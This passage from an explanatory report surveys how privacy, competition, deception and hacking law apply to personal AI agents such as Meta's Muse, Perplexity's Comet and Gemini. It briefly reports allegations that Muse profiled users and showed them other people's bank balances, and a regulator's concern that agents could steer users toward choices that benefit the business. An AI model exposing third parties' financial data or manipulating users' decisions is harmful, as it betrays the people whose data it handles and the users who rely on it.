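Open banking is a useful precedent. When someone lets a budgeting app read their bank account, the app also sees the people who paid them, whom the EDPB calls "silent parties". Under the EDPB's 2020 guidelines, the app can process these people's data to provide the service, but generally not for anything else. If the same rule applied to email, an assistant could read a friend's message to find a restaurant's address but couldn't build a record about the friend. This is relevant to the concern in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for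 non-users* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) that Muse's memory could take in facts about users' friends, family and contacts.

It is harder to justify processing a friend's message about an illness, because legitimate interest doesn't cover health data and the friend hasn't given explicit consent. If applied strictly, the law would bar a cloud assistant from most ordinary mailboxes. The Omnibus would relax this restriction.

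A company that gets senders' data from someone else must normally tell the senders, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. An assistant maker with millions of users will probably claim that exception. Senders can also object to the use of their data, but this right is of little use to someone who doesn't know the assistant exists.

### What data-protection authorities have said about agents

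The UK's regulator, the ICO, published a report on agents in January 2026. It states that organisations remain responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or build into their systems. It also identifies the unsolved problem of telling *controllers*, who decide why and how to process data, from *processors*, who act on a controller's behalf. When an assistant calls a connector that calls another company's service, this distinction determines who must obtain consent and who must honour its withdrawal. Inside Privacy notes that the report explicitly isn't formal guidance.

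In May, the ICO told the government that it would produce an AI code of practice and dedicated guidance on agents (ICO, 2026). *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that by October the regulator had obtained changes to data practices from ten AI developers, and quotes the ICO's Richard Nevinson as saying that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO then issued a call for evidence with a deadline of 20 November. Its six themes include security, logging and who is a controller, according to *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026). The responses will inform a statutory code.

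The ICO also works with the UK's competition, financial and communications regulators through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Their joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), sets out how existing law applies to personal agents. Their November letter to ministers (DRCF, 2026) adds what they expect of firms that bring agents to market. SCL's *When AI Acts* reports a concern from the competition regulator that bears directly on consent: agents could steer people towards choices that benefit the business, and people who rely on an agent may become less able to scrutinise what it does.

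The Dutch data protection authority warned in February 2026 against running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on systems that hold sensitive data. The Irish Data Protection Commission has stressed the position of people who write to an agent's user. So far the authorities have mostly issued warnings and general principles. None of these documents settles how long an "always allow" permission can last or how broad an agent's access to email can be.

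### Competition law and rival assistants

Competition law can require companies to open access that privacy law pushes them to restrict. The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes duties on a few very large platforms, called *gatekeepers*. Under Article 6(7), a gatekeeper must give other companies free and effective access to the same operating-system features that its own services use. If Gemini can read the screen or act in other apps on an Android phone, the developer of a rival assistant can demand equivalent access.

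In January 2026, the Commission opened proceedings, with a six-month timetable, to specify what this means for Android features that Gemini uses. Google objected that Android is already open and that further rules would compromise privacy and security. It attributed the push for those rules to competitors' grievances.

Apple has fought the Commission's requirements for longer. In a December 2024 paper, it said that Meta had made more requests for access than any other company, and warned that granting them could let Meta read people's messages and emails and see their calls. Meta replied that Apple was using privacy as an excuse to avoid competition. In March 2025, the Commission specified how Apple must open a set of iPhone features, including the forwarding of notifications to other companies' devices. Apple challenged this in court.

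Apple's worry has some substance, since Muse could read Signal messages on Android through notifications. But the Act gives a rival the same technical opportunity as the gatekeeper's own service, not the user's data. The user can still refuse access, and the rival must still comply with the GDPR. The Act also lets gatekeepers protect the system's integrity with measures that are strictly necessary, proportionate and justified. A clear prompt for every assistant would be much easier to defend under that test than a complete ban on rivals.

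Unequal prompts can break competition law as well. In March 2025, the French competition authority fined Apple €150 million over how it introduced its tracking prompt. The authority accepted the privacy aim but objected that other companies' apps had to ask users twice, while Apple had not held itself to the same standard. This objection resembles the complaint that Siri AI avoids the red buttons other agents face on a Mac. However, the European Commission has not designated macOS under the Digital Markets Act, as it has iOS, iPadOS, Android and Windows. A rival unhappy with Full Disk Access would therefore have to rely on general competition law and first show that Apple is dominant.

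### Deception and wiretap law in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose statements or omissions are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. In 2009 it applied this rule to consent in a case against the retailer Sears, which had paid customers $10 to install software that it said would track their "online browsing". The software also recorded data such as bank statements and drug prescription records. Sears disclosed this only deep in a licence agreement, and the FTC treated that as deceptive even though customers had clicked to accept. An assistant's maker could face a similar argument if it emphasises one list of connected apps while a device permission gives the assistant access to others.

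Companies can also be held liable for ignoring a refusal. In September 2025, a federal jury awarded about $425 million in damages against Google for collecting app data from people who had switched off a tracking setting.

The federal wiretap statute generally allows a communication to be intercepted if one party to it consents, so a user's permission usually protects the assistant's maker. California requires the consent of all parties. A lawsuit filed there in November 2025, *Thele v. Google*, alleges that Google switched on Gemini for Gmail, Chat and Meet without users' knowledge and left them to find the setting that turned it off. Google called such reports misleading and denied changing anyone's settings.

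Claims like this face two difficulties. First, courts often require that a message be intercepted in transit. An assistant that searches last month's mail may not meet that requirement, though one that reads each message on arrival comes closer. Second, judges disagree about when software counts as an outside listener rather than a tool of one party. In *Ambriz v. Google*, a 2025 case about AI in customer-service calls, the judge let the claim proceed because Google was allegedly capable of using the calls for its own purposes, such as improving its models. Other judges have required actual use. A binding promise not to train on messages may therefore help protect a company from such claims.

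Some lawmakers want assistants to have duties that don't depend on the user's consent. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* describes Senator Mark Warner's plan for a federal registry of trusted agents, which would have to act in the user's interest, like fiduciaries. This requirement closely resembles Solove's duty of loyalty.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

A user may consent to an agent that a website wants to keep out. *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (Campbell, 2026) describes a dispute that began in November 2025 between Amazon and Perplexity, whose Comet browser can shop on a user's behalf. In March 2026, a federal judge barred Comet from Amazon accounts, reasoning that it had the customers' permission but not Amazon's.

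The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned the order on 4 August. It found that Amazon was unlikely to prove that the tool had "accessed" its servers in violation of computer-hacking law (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). In the court's view, the user accesses the site through the agent (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The court also thought a ban "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*).

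Amazon called the tool "uniquely reckless" and asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The court was deciding only whether to keep a temporary order under hacking law, so Rijo goes too far in concluding that no statute now lets retailers bar such agents. Amazon may still have claims under its terms of use, and it can try to block agents technically, as Signal does. In 2016 the same court ruled against Power Ventures, a company that had its users' permission to enter their Facebook accounts but carried on after Facebook told it to stop. Power connected from its own computers, whereas Comet runs on the customer's. An agent such as Muse, which runs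 in its maker's data centre, may look more like Power.

The ruling could also disadvantage users, because if the user is the one who accesses the site, the website may hold the user responsible for what the agent does there.

### Official action on Muse

Meta launched Muse in the UK on 24 November 2026. In the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), chief executive Paul Arnold wrote that the regulator had told Meta beforehand that users "and the wider public" must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. The wider public includes people who only appear in someone else's messages. Meta agreed to a monitoring and reporting scheme, but it is voluntary. The competition and financial regulators issued their own statements the same day (Faisal, 2026, *UK Regulators Put Meta's Muse on Notice on Launch Day*).

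In the US, Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, is leading a multistate investigation into Meta's AI agent, Muse. MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026) attributes the investigation to reports that Muse had profiled users and shown them other people's bank balances. Meta has 30 days to answer a civil investigative demand, according to 96.7 KISS FM's *Montana AG Knudsen Opens Multistate Probe Into Meta's Muse AI Over Privacy*. Such a demand can compel a company to hand over documents, but it is not a finding that the company broke the law. Journalists could not compel Meta to hand over documents when they tried to establish whether Muse had leaked the balances or invented them.

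Meta launched Muse in the EU on 7 December. The setting that lets Meta use conversations to improve its models is on by default, according to GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls* (2026), although Meta says it excludes interactions that contain private messages. A setting that is on by default can't be consent under the GDPR, so Meta must rely on another legal ground for this training, presumably legitimate interest. If so, users have a right to object, but they have to find the switch under "Data controls" to use it.
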